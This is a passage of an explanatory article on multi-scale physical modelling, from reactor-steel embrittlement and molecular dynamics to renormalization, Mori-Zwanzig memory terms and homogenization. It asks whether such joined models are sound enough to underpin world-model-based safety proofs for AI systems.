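# Multi-scale scientific modelling: joining models across levels of description, and whether safety proofs can rest on the result

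## What does it mean to join models at different levels, and why would a safety proof need it?

Multi-scale modelling describes one physical system at several levels of detail and links the descriptions, so that a calculation at one level can use what scientists know at another. A level of description is a choice of variables together with the laws that govern them. Water, for example, can be described as molecules pulling on one another or as a smooth fluid with a pressure and a velocity at every point. When two models describe the same system, the more detailed one is called the fine model and the other the coarse model. Chemists, engineers and climate scientists all work this way, mostly because no computer can run the finest description of systems as large as the ones they study. Some AI safety researchers now want to use joined models as the basis for proofs that an AI system will do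 no harm.

### One vessel, five descriptions

The steel pressure vessel of a nuclear reactor is a useful example because its safety depends on every level. According to Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfolding an Atomistic World*, such a vessel has walls hundreds of millimetres thick, stands more than 10 metres high, and works at 285 to 304 °C and roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure for 40 to 60 years. Throughout that time, fast neutrons from the core knock atoms in the wall out of place. The resulting defects gather into clusters, which obstruct the small slips that let metal bend, and the steel slowly turns brittle. The operator needs to know how this damage, which starts with single atoms, will affect a ten-metre vessel over half a century.

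The figures below are orders of magnitude, and neighbouring levels overlap.

| Level | Variables | Law | Length | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrons | Wave functions, or the density of electrons in space | Schrödinger's equation, nearly always in an approximate form | 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁹ m | 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻¹² s |
| Atoms | Position and momentum of each atom | Newton's equations, with a formula for the forces between atoms | 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁶ m | 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁶ s |
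| Crystal grains | Orientation of each grain, density of defects | Rate equations for defects, rules for slip within a crystal | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ m | Seconds to years |
| Continuum | Stress, strain and temperature in the steel; pressure and velocity in the water | Conservation of mass, momentum and energy, plus material laws | 10⁻³ to 1 m | Milliseconds to hours |
| Plant component | Wall temperature, neutron dose so far, toughness, size of the largest crack | Engineering formulas fitted to tests and service records | About 10 m | Decades |

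In every row, the state of a model is the set of values that fixes its condition at one instant, and the dynamics is the rule for how the state changes over time. For atoms, the state is a list of positions q and momenta p. *MDGYM* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on molecular simulation, gives the usual dynamics, in which each position changes at the rate p/m, where m is the atom's mass, and each momentum changes at the rate −∂V/∂q, where V is the potential energy of the whole arrangement. A parameter is a number that the dynamics contains but does not determine, such as the stiffness of the steel. A boundary condition is what the modeller assumes at the edge of the model, such as the temperature of the water against the inner wall.

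A closure is a formula that expresses the effect of the variables a coarse model omits through the ones it retains, so that the modeller can solve the coarse equations. The continuum equations for the wall balance the forces on each small piece of steel, but they don't determine how much stress a given stretch produces, because that depends on the bonds between atoms, which the model omits. The closure here is the rule that stress grows in proportion to strain. For a solid that responds alike in all directions, the rule has only two parameters, the elastic coefficients. In *The Tyranny of Scales*, the philosopher of physics Batterman (2011) asks how knowledge of the lower levels could explain why so few numbers are enough. Closures for steel under neutron bombardment are harder to obtain. Han and colleagues point out that the engineering models of embrittlement rely on fitted closures that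 are hard to derive or check, because events among atoms govern the long-term behaviour.

Coupling means using the output of one model as the input of another. The interface is where the two models meet.

### Why nobody computes it all from the atoms

Storage alone makes it impractical to skip the coarser levels and follow every atom, even in a gram of water. Molecular dynamics, the method for doing this, computes the force on each atom, moves all the atoms forward by a very short time, and repeats. A gram of water has about 3.3 × 10²² molecules, or 10²³ atoms. *DL_POLY 5* (2025), which describes a widely used simulation program, puts the positions of 100 million atoms at about 1.2 gigabytes for a single instant. At that rate, one snapshot of the gram would take over a trillion terabytes.

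Time is the worse obstacle. Each step has to be short enough to follow the fastest motion in the system. In water this is the stretching of the bond between oxygen and hydrogen, which goes through a full cycle in about 10 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds), so *MDGYM* gives a limit of about one femtosecond per step. For metals, *Multi-scale modeling of high strain rate deformation and spall fracture* (2026) cites a rule of thumb that an atom should move no more than a twentieth of the distance to its nearest neighbour in one step, which again means femtoseconds or less. One second of simulated time therefore takes about 10¹⁵ steps. Extra processors can divide up the atoms, but each step still has to wait for the previous one to finish.

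The record runs show that progress on the two obstacles has been very different. *Multiscale light-matter dynamics in quantum materials* (Razakh, Pennycook and colleagues, 2025) simulated 1.23 trillion atoms of lead titanate on the Aurora supercomputer. *Extreme-Scale Atomistic Simulation of Real-Temperature Magnetic Skyrmion Dynamics by Coupled Spin-Lattice Modeling* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reached 1.34 trillion atoms of iron germanide, a magnetic compound, on 12.45 million processor cores. According to its table of earlier work, a leading run of this kind in 2020 had 127 million atoms of copper. The number of atoms has therefore grown ten-thousandfold in six years, but the length of each side has grown only roughly twentyfold. The 2026 block still measures about 3 by 2.4 by 2.4 micrometres, the size of a bacterium. Large runs also need less hardware than before. *Unlocking Multi-Component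 Bulk-Materials Molecular Dynamics with a Small-Footprint Machine Learning Interatomic Potential* (2026) reports simulating about a billion atoms on 144 graphics processors, which used to take tens of thousands.

Simulated time has not kept pace. Chen and colleagues' largest run took 1.82 × 10⁻¹¹ seconds per atom per step, or about 24 seconds per step for the whole block. At a femtosecond per step, simulating a nanosecond would take nine months, and simulating a second would take some 770 million years. At the same speed per atom, one step for the gram of water would take about 58,000 years.

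Simulations of smaller samples can cover longer times. *Engineering Supercomputing Platforms for Biomolecular Applications* (2025) gives nanoseconds to microseconds as the usual range for atomistic work, over hundreds of nanometres. *Molecular motion at the experimental glass transition* (2025) simulated about a tenth of a millisecond with a simplified model of a molecular liquid. Special hardware also helps. According to insideHPC's *Sandia* (2024), Sandia National Laboratories announced in 2024 that a chip the size of a whole silicon wafer had run 457 times as many steps per second as the fastest supercomputer could. Even a tenth of a millisecond is far shorter than a vessel's service life, which is more than 10⁹ seconds.

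All of this takes the forces between atoms as known, but those forces come from the electrons, which in practice are themselves modelled only approximately. Razakh and colleagues recall that the computation needed for an exact treatment grows exponentially with the number of electrons. Density functional theory, the standard approximation, replaces this intractable problem with many single-electron problems, so the computation grows only as the cube of the number of electrons. In later variants it grows in direct proportion to that number. *Extreme-Scale Linear-Scaling Kohn-Sham DFT at 100 Million Atoms* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a calculation of this linear-scaling kind at the size in its title. High accuracy takes far more computation. The calculation that won the 2026 Gordon Bell Prize for supercomputing treated one small metal cluster in a nitrogen-fixing enzyme and used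 20,480 nodes of an exascale machine, as 赵 (2026) reported in *祝贺！十人中国超算团队摘下2026年戈登·贝尔奖*.

Specialists in reactor steel avoid the femtosecond limit by leaving out atomic vibrations. Their kinetic Monte Carlo simulations jump from one significant event to the next, typically an atom hopping into an empty neighbouring site, and advance the clock by the expected wait between events. A bigger block has more possible events, so each jump covers less time, and many hops undo the previous one. Han and colleagues estimate that the best earlier programs would need about 30 years of supercomputer time to simulate one year of vessel life. The largest simulation on record, with 20 quadrillion atoms, covers around 10⁵ cubic micrometres, a cube about a twentieth of a millimetre wide.

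Han and colleagues propose simulating many separate boxes of steel rather than the whole vessel atom by atom. Each box is about 2.5 micrometres across and set to the temperature and neutron dose of its place in the wall. They take statistics over all the boxes. The boxes exchange nothing because, they argue, mobile defects interact over less than about 100 nanometres, so everything relevant happens inside a box. That is reasonable for the clustering of defects, but a crack that runs through thousands of boxes would seem to have no place in the scheme, and some coarser model would have to supply it. The evidence so far consists of speed measurements and a close match with conventional kinetic Monte Carlo at several temperatures. Han and colleagues do not report completing a simulated year for a whole vessel. Their largest timing run used 819,200 boxes of two trillion atoms each, which adds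 up to about a fiftieth of a cubic millimetre of steel.

### Two ways of linking levels

No single row of the table is enough, so modellers join rows, which they do in two basic ways. The simpler way is to run the fine model beforehand and pass a few numbers upward. Researchers usually get the forces in molecular dynamics like this. They calculate the energies of many small arrangements of atoms at the electron level, then fit a fast formula to the results, now often a neural network. *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (2026) calls a formula of this kind a machine-learning interatomic potential. The same method could be used for the whole vessel. Electron calculations would give the energy an atom needs to hop, atomic simulations of the hops would give the rates at which clusters grow, a grain model would give the hardness that results from the clusters, and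 so on up to the toughness figure in the operator's formula.

This saves computation because the detailed model runs only once, but someone has to guess in advance which conditions the coarse model will be used for. Han and colleagues, for example, trained their model on temperatures from 230 to 400 °C, which comfortably covers normal operation. A wall that overheated in an accident could leave that range, and a fitted formula would still return a number for temperatures it was not trained on.

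The other way is to run both models at once and let them exchange data. Chemists do this when they treat the reacting part of a large molecule with quantum mechanics and the rest with classical forces. The fine model can then respond to conditions as they arise, but the joint simulation can run no faster than the fine model. The modeller also has to decide what data the models exchange and how often.

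Razakh and colleagues used both ways in one study of how a laser pulse rearranges the electric polarisation of a crystal. Their electron-level program runs two levels at once, advancing electrons in steps of about one attosecond (10⁻¹⁸ seconds) and atoms in steps of about a thousand attoseconds. After each atomic step, the atomic part passes on the small change in the forces that the electrons feel and receives the change in how the electrons occupy their energy levels. The link to the trillion-atom model carries much less information. The electron-level program finishes its run, then passes up the number of electrons that the light has excited in each region. The large model uses this number to set the mix of two force formulas, one for the undisturbed crystal and one for the excited crystal.

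### What a safety proof asks of the model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world outside it, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or at least a quantitative bound, that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. Suppose an AI runs the cooling of the reactor, and the verifier proves that the stress in the wall will never exceed what the steel can bear. If the world model omits the embrittlement of one weld, the vessel may crack even though the proof is mathematically correct. The paper quantifies how safety depends on the model's accuracy. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy proven safe is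 safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is one in a thousand and n is a thousand, that lower bound is about 37%.

A safety proof would need several levels because people state safety requirements about vessels, cities and patients, whereas the laws that scientists trust most concern particles, and no verifier could practically work through 10²³ atoms. In their most ambitious proposal for a physical world model, Dalrymple and colleagues would therefore use some approximate models as components of others, much as physicists treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. They list the immense computational complexity among the main difficulties.

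Another difficulty is that scientists mostly judge a coarse model by its average accuracy, whereas a proof needs the model to be sound. Average accuracy means that the model's predictions are close to measurements or to a finer simulation over a set of typical cases. Soundness means that the coarse model allows every behaviour of the fine system, as seen at the coarse level. Under the definition of guaranteed safe AI, the world model should therefore cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of allowing too much.

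A model can be accurate on average without being sound, or the reverse. A curve of toughness against neutron dose that runs through the middle of the test results is accurate on average, but roughly half the specimens were weaker than it predicts. A band wide enough to contain every possible specimen is sound, but if it is very wide the verifier can prove nothing useful with it. Learned force formulas may fail even when they are accurate on average. Razakh and colleagues note that small errors occasionally produce an unphysical force that can halt a simulation, and that the number of such forces rises in proportion to the size and length of the run. For one accurate formula, the time to failure scaled as the number of atoms to the power −0.29, so going from a million atoms to a trillion would shorten it about 55-fold. A smoother training method improved the exponent to −0.14, which would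 shorten it only about sevenfold. Making failures rarer helps people who run simulations, but a verifier would need to know that failures cannot happen, or have a bound on how often they do. Whether joined models can support a safety proof depends on that difference.

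## How is a coarse model obtained from a fine one?

Coarse-graining means replacing many fine variables with a few that summarise them, then finding the law those few obey. Physicists have two general theories of how to do this. The renormalization group grew out of the study of matter in equilibrium, such as a magnet at a steady temperature, and is meant to give the correct probabilities of large-scale patterns. The Mori-Zwanzig formalism gives equations for how the retained variables of a system in motion change. Both begin with an exact calculation. Errors enter when the result is too complicated to use and the modeller has to drop part of it.

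### Removing every second spin

The standard example is the Ising model, a simplified magnet made of spins that each point up (+1) or down (−1). In one dimension the spins form a chain, and each interacts only with its two neighbours. The coupling K is the strength of this interaction divided by the temperature. Each pair of neighbours contributes a factor exp(K) to the probability of an arrangement if the two spins agree, and exp(−K) if they disagree. A large K, which corresponds to a low temperature, therefore favours long runs of aligned spins.

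Decimation removes every second spin. Singh and Singh (2024), in *Real Space Renormalization Group for One-Dimensional Ising Chains*, work through the calculation for three neighbours s₁, s₂ and s₃. To remove s₂, they add up the factors for s₂ = +1 and s₂ = −1. The sum is exp(2K) + exp(−2K) if s₁ and s₃ agree, and 2 if they disagree. A direct coupling K' between s₁ and s₃ would make agreement more likely than disagreement by a factor of exp(2K'). The two descriptions match when

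exp(2K') = ½ [exp(2K) + exp(−2K)], which is equivalent to tanh K' = (tanh K)².

For K = 1, tanh K is 0.762, its square is 0.580, and K' is about 0.66. The new chain has half as many spins, twice as far apart, and exactly the same form as the old one. Repeating the step gives couplings of 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01.

Erdmenger, Grosvenor and Jefferson (2021), in *Towards quantifying information flows*, show that any average involving only the retained spins is the same before and after decimation. The coarse chain no longer contains the information needed to compute averages over the removed spins. But every arrangement of the retained spins keeps its original probability, so this coarse model is both accurate and sound.

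In two dimensions the same step no longer preserves the form of the model. Suppose the modeller removes spins from a square lattice in a checkerboard pattern. Summing over a removed spin leaves a factor that depends on its four neighbours: 2 cosh 4K if all four agree, 2 cosh 2K if one differs, and 2 if they split evenly. A single new coupling cannot reproduce all three values. *Interplay Between Approximation Theory and Renormalization Group* (2021) explains that two more kinds of coupling arise, one between next-nearest neighbours and one among four spins. If K is 0.5, the new nearest-neighbour coupling is 0.331, the next-nearest one 0.166 and the four-spin one −0.051. The next round of decimation starts from all of these and produces more. According to *From Qubit to Qubit* (2026), a quantum mechanics textbook, the exact procedure generates infinitely many.

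The modeller therefore has to truncate the list, and the result depends heavily on how this is done. Keeping only the nearest-neighbour coupling gives the rule K' = ¼ ln cosh 4K. K' is then smaller than K for every positive K, so the coupling shrinks towards zero as the rule is repeated, as it does in the chain. The truncated model never becomes magnetic, whereas the real two-dimensional Ising model does so once K exceeds about 0.441. A better truncation drops the four-spin coupling but adds the next-nearest-neighbour coupling to the nearest-neighbour one, which gives K' = ⅜ ln cosh 4K. The transition then reappears at K = 0.507, the value given in *Thermodynamics and Feature Extraction by Machine Learning* (2018), which is about 15% too high. *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (2021) describes this growth in the number of interactions as typical of decimation and reports that an approximation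 the physicist Kenneth Wilson tried in 1975 compared poorly with the exact results.

### Why some fine detail stops mattering

Decimation is one version of a more general procedure, averaging over small blocks. *100 Years of the (Critical) Ising Model on the Hypercubic Lattice* (2022) traces the idea to a 1966 paper by Leo Kadanoff. Kadanoff's *Relating Theories via Renormalization* (2011) illustrates it with a square of 81 spins divided into nine blocks of nine. Each block gets a single new spin that points the way most of its members do. The modeller then rescales lengths so that the new spins are as far apart as the original ones were, and works out the couplings between the new spins.

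The 1966 argument rests on the assumption that blocks interact just as single spins do, with only the temperature and the magnetic field rescaled. This is hard to justify, since a block of nine spins has 512 arrangements and a single spin has two. *Rethinking Renormalization for Quantum Phase Transitions* quotes Wilson's remark that the block picture is, "although absurd, [...] the basis for generalizations which are not absurd". His own theory, published in 1971, starts with every coupling that the symmetries of the problem allow, so nobody has to guess which ones will be needed. It treats each round of averaging as a rule that turns one list of couplings into another, and follows the list through many rounds.

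A fixed point is a list of couplings that the rule leaves unchanged. The Ising chain has only two, at K = 0 and at infinite K, and every finite coupling flows towards zero. Widely separated spins in the chain are therefore independent at any temperature above absolute zero. In two or more dimensions, a system can also have a critical point, where the difference between two phases vanishes and correlated regions grow without limit. Kadanoff explains that the couplings there settle at finite values. The system then looks statistically the same at every magnification.

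Close to a fixed point, the rule becomes simple. Suitable combinations of the couplings each change independently. If h is how far one such combination lies from its fixed-point value, and a round of averaging enlarges the spacing by a factor ℓ, the new distance is

h' = ℓ^y h,

where the exponent y differs from one combination to another. A coupling is relevant if y is positive, because it then grows with scale, and irrelevant if y is negative. (Zero is a rare borderline case, which physicists call marginal.) Suppose each round doubles the spacing. After ten rounds, a relevant coupling with y = 1 has grown about a thousandfold, while an irrelevant one with y = −2 has shrunk to about a millionth of its original size. The relevant couplings of the two-dimensional Ising model are the distance from the critical temperature and the magnetic field. The infinitely many others that averaging creates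 die out near the critical point.

This explains universality, the observation that systems with different fine structure behave identically near their critical points. Square and triangular lattices have different couplings, but if both flow to the same fixed point, they share critical exponents, such as the one that sets how fast correlated regions grow as the temperature approaches its critical value. According to *100 Years of the (Critical) Ising Model on the Hypercubic Lattice*, Kadanoff and Robert Griffiths each stated the universality hypothesis explicitly in 1971. A system's universality class depends on the number of dimensions, the symmetry of the spins and how quickly the couplings weaken with distance.

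Whether a modeller can safely ignore a detail therefore depends on the question. Irrelevant couplings don't affect the critical exponents, but *From Qubit to Qubit* notes that they shift the critical temperature. An engineer who needs to know the temperature at which a particular magnet loses its magnetism has to keep them. The general argument also assumes that repeated averaging converges and that different lattices reach the same fixed point. (A later section discusses some specially built models for which no algorithm can determine where the flow leads.) A verifier that relied on universality would need a proof that the real material satisfies these assumptions, and even then could draw conclusions only about quantities that the irrelevant couplings do not affect.

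### Eliminating variables from a system in motion

Equilibrium probabilities do not determine how fast anything happens. For that, physicists turn to the Mori-Zwanzig formalism, which shows what becomes of the equations of motion when variables drop out. Two variables are enough to see how it works:

dx/dt = −x + y

dy/dt = x − d·y

The modeller wants to keep x and eliminate y. Without coupling, x would decay at rate 1 and y at rate d, so d measures the scale separation, the gap between their speeds.

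The first step is to solve the second equation for y as though the whole history of x were known:

y(t) = exp(−dt) y(0) + ∫₀ᵗ exp(−ds) x(t − s) ds.

Substituting this into the first equation removes y:

dx/dt = −x(t) + ∫₀ᵗ exp(−ds) x(t − s) ds + exp(−dt) y(0).

This equation is exact. The term −x(t) depends only on the present state. The integral is the memory term, which arises because past values of x affected y and y now affects x. Its weighting factor, exp(−ds), is the memory kernel, which decays over a time of about 1/d. The final term is the effect of y's starting value. Physicists call it noise, but *Inverse problems for history-enriched linear model reduction* (Vijaywargiya and Biros, 2026) points out that it is deterministic and gets its name because the retained variables alone cannot determine it.

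If d is large, the kernel fades before x has changed much. The modeller can then replace x(t − s) by x(t), which turns the integral into x(t)/d once the starting transient has passed. The noise term also dies away, leaving a model without memory, dx/dt = −(1 − 1/d) x. The modeller can easily check the approximation by comparing its decay rate, 1 − 1/d, with the exact slow decay rate, ½ [1 + d − √((d − 1)² + 4)].

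| d | True slow decay rate | Rate with instantaneous memory | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9899 | 0.9900 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.890 | 0.900 | 1.1% |
| 2 | 0.382 | 0.500 | 31% |

Deleting the memory term altogether would be worse, since it gives a rate of 1 whatever the value of d.

In this example, the memoryless model's error can make an unsafe part look safe. Suppose x is the excess temperature of a machine part, d is 2, and the safety specification requires x to fall from 1 to below 0.1 within five units of time. With y starting at zero, the memoryless model predicts that x will be 0.082 at the deadline, so the part passes even though the true value, 0.107, is above the limit.

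The memory term can be kept, but computing it exactly is usually as hard as running the fine model. Wang, Benner and Heiland (2026), in *Partial Observation of Linear Systems with the Mori-Zwanzig Formalism*, derive the same three terms for any linear system. The kernel is A₁₂ exp(s A₂₂) A₂₁, where the matrix A₂₂ describes how the omitted variables act on one another, A₁₂ how they act on the retained variables, and A₂₁ how the retained variables act on them. A₂₂ is the single number −d in the toy system, but it would have 10²³ rows in a system with 10²³ omitted variables. Nonlinear systems generally have no such formula. Their kernels depend on the orthogonal dynamics, an artificial motion that isolates whatever the retained variables cannot account for. Wang and colleagues note that computing this motion typically means solving the full high-dimensional system.

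The formalism is still useful because it gives the form of the missing terms, which researchers can estimate from a limited number of fine simulations. This matters most when the scales are not widely separated, as in turbulence, because there is then little justification for treating the memory as instantaneous.

### Memory terms learned from data

Burgers' equation is a simple test case, a one-dimensional relative of the equations of fluid flow, in which waves steepen while viscosity smooths them out. Williams, Qadeer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-informed traditional and generative Mori-Zwanzig—reduced models for multiscale systems*, expanded its solutions in patterns learned by a neural network, kept the leading patterns and estimated how the memory of the discarded ones affected them. On an independent test case, the average error was 6.6% without memory and 2.9% with it. The advantage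 disappeared towards the end of the run, and they suggest that longer times may require a more elaborate kernel than the linear one they used. They also found that the memory integral typically needed a time step about 100 times smaller than either the full model or the memoryless one, which could cancel much of the computational saving from coarse-graining.

Chemists need memory terms for coarse-grained molecular dynamics, which follows a few collective variables, such as the length of a molecule or the angles of its backbone, instead of every atom. They use it to study processes that last longer than atomic simulations can cover. The processes that Weare and Dinner (2026) review in *Machine learning kinetics from molecular dynamics data* take from a thousandth of a second to several hours.

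The average force on a collective variable q comes from its free energy, U(q) = −k_B T ln ρ(q), where ρ(q) is the equilibrium probability of finding the molecule at q, T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. If the modeller matches the noise to the friction, a model with the right U reproduces the equilibrium probabilities whatever its memory kernel, which represents the drag of the omitted atoms. The kernel still affects how quickly the molecule changes shape.

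*A unified framework for data-driven construction of stochastic reduced models* (She, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one kernel could serve for every shape. It compared two coarse models with the same U, one with a uniform kernel and one with a kernel that depended on q. For a chain of 16 atoms, with the distance between its ends as the only retained variable, both models closely matched the average correlation of velocities over time. But the uniform kernel failed for particular starting lengths, and it gave the wrong distribution for how long the chain stays in a rare, highly stretched state. A similar problem appeared with alanine dipeptide, a small molecule simulated in a bath of 384 water molecules and described by two angles. The uniform kernel gave inaccurate times for the jumps between the molecule's stable shapes, while the kernel that varied with shape came consistently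 closer to the full simulation. Someone who checked only the average correlation would have accepted a model that was wrong about rare events, which safety specifications are often about.

A much larger test concerns small particles in turbulent flow. In *Data-driven Mori-Zwanzig modeling of Lagrangian particle dynamics in turbulent flows*, de Wit, Gabbana and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on five million particle paths from a simulation that resolved the whole flow on a grid of 1,024³ points. Their model omits the noise term and predicts a particle's acceleration, and how the fluid velocity varies around it, from the recent history of both. They added a weak damping force by hand because the predicted velocities could otherwise drift without limit.

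Individual predictions stayed close to the true paths for about one Kolmogorov time, the time scale of the fastest motions in the flow. Turbulence is chaotic, so no model could follow a particular path for much longer. The model's statistics stayed accurate for far longer, even though it was trained on stretches of only half a Kolmogorov time. The mean square of the acceleration was within 2% of the full simulation's value, and the mean fourth power was within 14%. The fourth power weights rare, large accelerations much more heavily, so its larger error suggests that the model is less reliable for extremes than for typical motion. A network of the same size without memory did worse, particularly on how accelerations persist over time, and enlarging it barely helped.

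De Wit and colleagues also started their model from conditions absent from the training data, with the fluid at rest apart from slight random disturbances. After roughly ten Kolmogorov times, the accelerations had settled into the right distribution. This is encouraging, but the turbulence was still of the kind the model had learned, and a different flow would be a harder test. They leave training at higher Reynolds numbers, where eddies span a wider range of sizes, to future work.

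More data will not always determine the memory term. Vijaywargiya and Biros analysed this problem for linear systems with perfect measurements and no random forcing. If the system's laws stay the same over time, recordings of the retained variables determine the memory kernel uniquely, provided that the starting values of the omitted variables and any outside forcing are also known. If the laws change over time and the omitted variables go unrecorded after the start, the problem has no unique solution. They obtain a usable answer by favouring operators that vary smoothly in time. A reactor wall that grows brittle while its instruments record only temperature and pressure seems to be such a case, so any memory term fitted to its records would depend partly on an assumption about how smoothly the steel ages.

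## When does averaging over small structure give a reliable large-scale equation?

Many materials have a fixed fine structure, such as the fibres in a composite or the pores in a rock. Homogenization is the branch of mathematics that replaces such a material with a smoother one that behaves the same way on large scales. It produces a large-scale law, called an effective equation, in which the small structure appears only through a few averaged coefficients. When the structure is regular and much smaller than the object, mathematicians can prove how far the solution of the effective equation can be from the true one. Other methods are needed when the structure is not much smaller than the object, or when nobody can write down the effective equation.

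### Heat through a layered wall

Suppose a wall consists of equally thick layers of two materials with conductivities of 1 and 100. (Conductivity is the heat flow per unit area per unit temperature gradient.) Heat crossing the layers passes through each at the same rate q, so the temperature gradient is q in the insulating layers and q/100 in the conducting ones. The average gradient is ½(q + q/100) = 0.505q, so the effective conductivity is 1/0.505, or 1.98, the harmonic mean of 1 and 100. When heat flows along the layers, the gradient is the same in both materials, so the two flows average and the effective conductivity is the arithmetic mean, 50.5.

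Using the arithmetic mean for heat crossing the wall would overestimate the flow by a factor of about 25. The finite element method, the standard tool of engineering simulation, produces the same error on a coarse mesh. It divides the object into cells and usually approximates the temperature in each by a straight line. If a cell is much wider than the layers, the straight line gives both materials the same temperature gradient, so the program in effect uses the arithmetic mean, 50.5.

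The proportions of a mixture therefore don't determine its conductivity. A two-dimensional checkerboard of the same materials has an effective conductivity of 10, the geometric mean. The conductivity of any equal-volume arrangement is guaranteed to lie between 1.98 and 50.5, but that range is too wide to be much use. For three-dimensional mixtures that conduct equally in all directions, the classical Hashin-Shtrikman bounds narrow the range to between 3.8 and 40.7.

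### The cell problem

To do better, the modeller has to use the geometry. E and Engquist, in *The Heterogeneous Multi-Scale Method*, a review from the early 2000s, take as their standard example the steady equation

−∇·(a(x/ε) ∇u^ε) = f,

where u^ε is the temperature, f is the heat source, and the conductivity a repeats with a period ε that is small compared with the object. The two-scale expansion starts from the guess that the temperature is a smooth trend plus small ripples:

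u^ε(x) = u₀(x) + ε u₁(x, y) + ε² u₂(x, y) + …, with y = x/ε.

The method treats the position in the object, x, and the position within one period, y, as independent variables. A derivative then becomes ∂/∂x + (1/ε) ∂/∂y, and terms with equal powers of ε have to balance separately. The terms in 1/ε show that the ripple is proportional to the local gradient of the trend, u₁ = Σⱼ χⱼ(y) ∂u₀/∂xⱼ. Each function χⱼ solves the cell problem, a heat-flow calculation on a single period:

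−∇_y·[a(y)(eⱼ + ∇_y χⱼ)] = 0, with χⱼ periodic.

Here eⱼ is a unit temperature gradient in direction j, and χⱼ describes how the structure distorts it. The terms without ε, averaged over one period, give the effective equation −∇·(A∇u₀) = f, whose coefficients are

A_ij = ∫ a(y)(δ_ij + ∂χⱼ/∂yᵢ) dy,

where δ_ij is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. In the layered wall, a gradient along the layers suffers no distortion, so χ is zero and the integral is the arithmetic mean. Across the layers, the cell problem requires a(1 + χ′) to be constant, which leads back to the harmonic mean. Three-dimensional structures rarely have such formulas, but a computer has to solve only three cell problems, one for each direction.

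The wall also shows how the error depends on ε, which is 1/N for a wall with N pairs of layers. When the faces are held at temperatures 0 and 1, the effective equation predicts that temperature rises in a straight line across the wall, whereas the true temperature rises almost entirely within the insulating layers. The largest gap between the two is 0.49ε, which is 4.9% of the temperature difference across the wall for ten pairs and 0.49% for a hundred. The error in the gradient does not shrink as the layers get thinner, because the predicted gradient is 1 everywhere, while the true gradient is always 1.98 in the insulating layers and 0.02 in the conducting ones.

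In homogenization generally, gradients and heat flows converge only weakly, as Liao, Liu and Ming (2026) recall in *A Concurrent Global-Local Numerical Method for Multiscale Parabolic Equations*. Averages of these quantities over any fixed region approach the predicted values, but values at single points need not. A modeller who knows the structure can recover the local gradient by adding the ripple εu₁ to the trend. For the wall, this gives gradients of exactly 1.98 and 0.02.

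### Where the averages mislead

If a surface is held at a fixed temperature, the true solution has no ripple there, but the expansion generally does, so its gradient is wrong in a strip about one period wide. If the period is a fraction ε of the object's size, this strip takes up a fraction of about ε of the volume. The error within the strip doesn't shrink as ε does, so the root-mean-square gradient error over the whole object typically falls only as √ε, even with the ripple included. For a period of one hundredth of the object's size, that is roughly 10% rather than 1%, times a constant that depends on the problem.

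High contrast in conductivity between the materials can change the form of the large-scale equation as well as the size of its error. Heat takes a time of about ε²/a to soak into an inclusion of width ε and conductivity a. In units where the object has size 1 and the surrounding material has conductivity 1, an inclusion with ε = 0.01 and a = 0.0001 takes a time of about 1 to heat up, which is as long as heat takes to cross the whole object. The inclusions' temperature then lags behind that of their surroundings, so the large-scale equation needs a memory term like those the Mori-Zwanzig formalism produces.

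A random medium has no single period on which to solve a cell problem. E and Engquist recommend a sample wider than the correlation length, the distance over which the structure at one point is related to that at another, and suggest averaging over several samples. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each layer of the wall has conductivity 1 or 100. The average resistance per layer is still 0.505 times that of an insulating layer, so the effective conductivity is still 1.98. But the conductivity of a particular wall typically differs from this value by about 10% for 100 layers and about 1% for 10,000. A 100-layer wall could also be made entirely of conductor, with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so any useful guarantee has to be probabilistic.

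Averages are least useful for predicting failure, because a material usually breaks where the stress is highest. A small round hole in a stretched plate triples the stress at its edge, whatever the hole's size. Yet well-separated holes that take up 1% of the plate lower its effective stiffness by only about 3%. With smaller holes, the effective equation predicts more accurately how far the plate stretches, but the peak stress doesn't change. A verifier that checked only the averaged stress against the strength of the solid metal could approve a plate that would tear. The modeller could multiply the averaged stress by three before checking it, but only if they knew that the holes were round and far apart.

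Homogenization fails at the tip of a crack because it needs a region that contains many grains but over which the average stress barely changes. In an elastic continuum, the stress near the tip varies as one over the square root of the distance from it, so no such region exists within a few grains of the tip. E and Engquist place cracks in a class of problems where ordinary coarse models work well far from the defect but a finer model is needed near it.

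Liao and colleagues keep the fine model near the defect by using the conductivity

b = ρa + (1 − ρ)A,

where ρ is 1 around the defect and 0 far away. They prove that this mixture distorts the large-scale coefficient by at most a constant times ρ(1 − ρ), which vanishes wherever ρ is 0 or 1. An abrupt switch between the two models therefore does no harm in this respect, and their analysis suggests that it may even reduce the local error. Both models here are heat equations. Joining atoms to a continuum creates further errors, such as ghost forces, which a later section explains.

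### Keeping an error bound without scale separation

Rock, bone and many composites have structure at every size from microscopic to nearly that of the object, so no small ε exists. Localized orthogonal decomposition (LOD) still computes on a coarse mesh, but replaces the finite element method's straight-line functions with functions fitted to the material. It first defines the fine-scale functions as those whose coarse averages are all zero. It then corrects each coarse function so that it is orthogonal in energy to all the fine-scale ones. In the layered wall, a corrected function rises steeply through the insulating layers and hardly at all through the conducting ones, so the program no longer uses the value 50.5.

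An exact correction extends over the whole object and would be as expensive as the full problem. But it decays exponentially with distance, so the program can compute it on a patch of m layers of coarse cells and ignore the rest. *Localization of Elliptic Multiscale Problems* (2011) proves a bound which, in simplified form, is

energy error ≤ C (H + m^(d/2) θ^m / H) × (size of the source),

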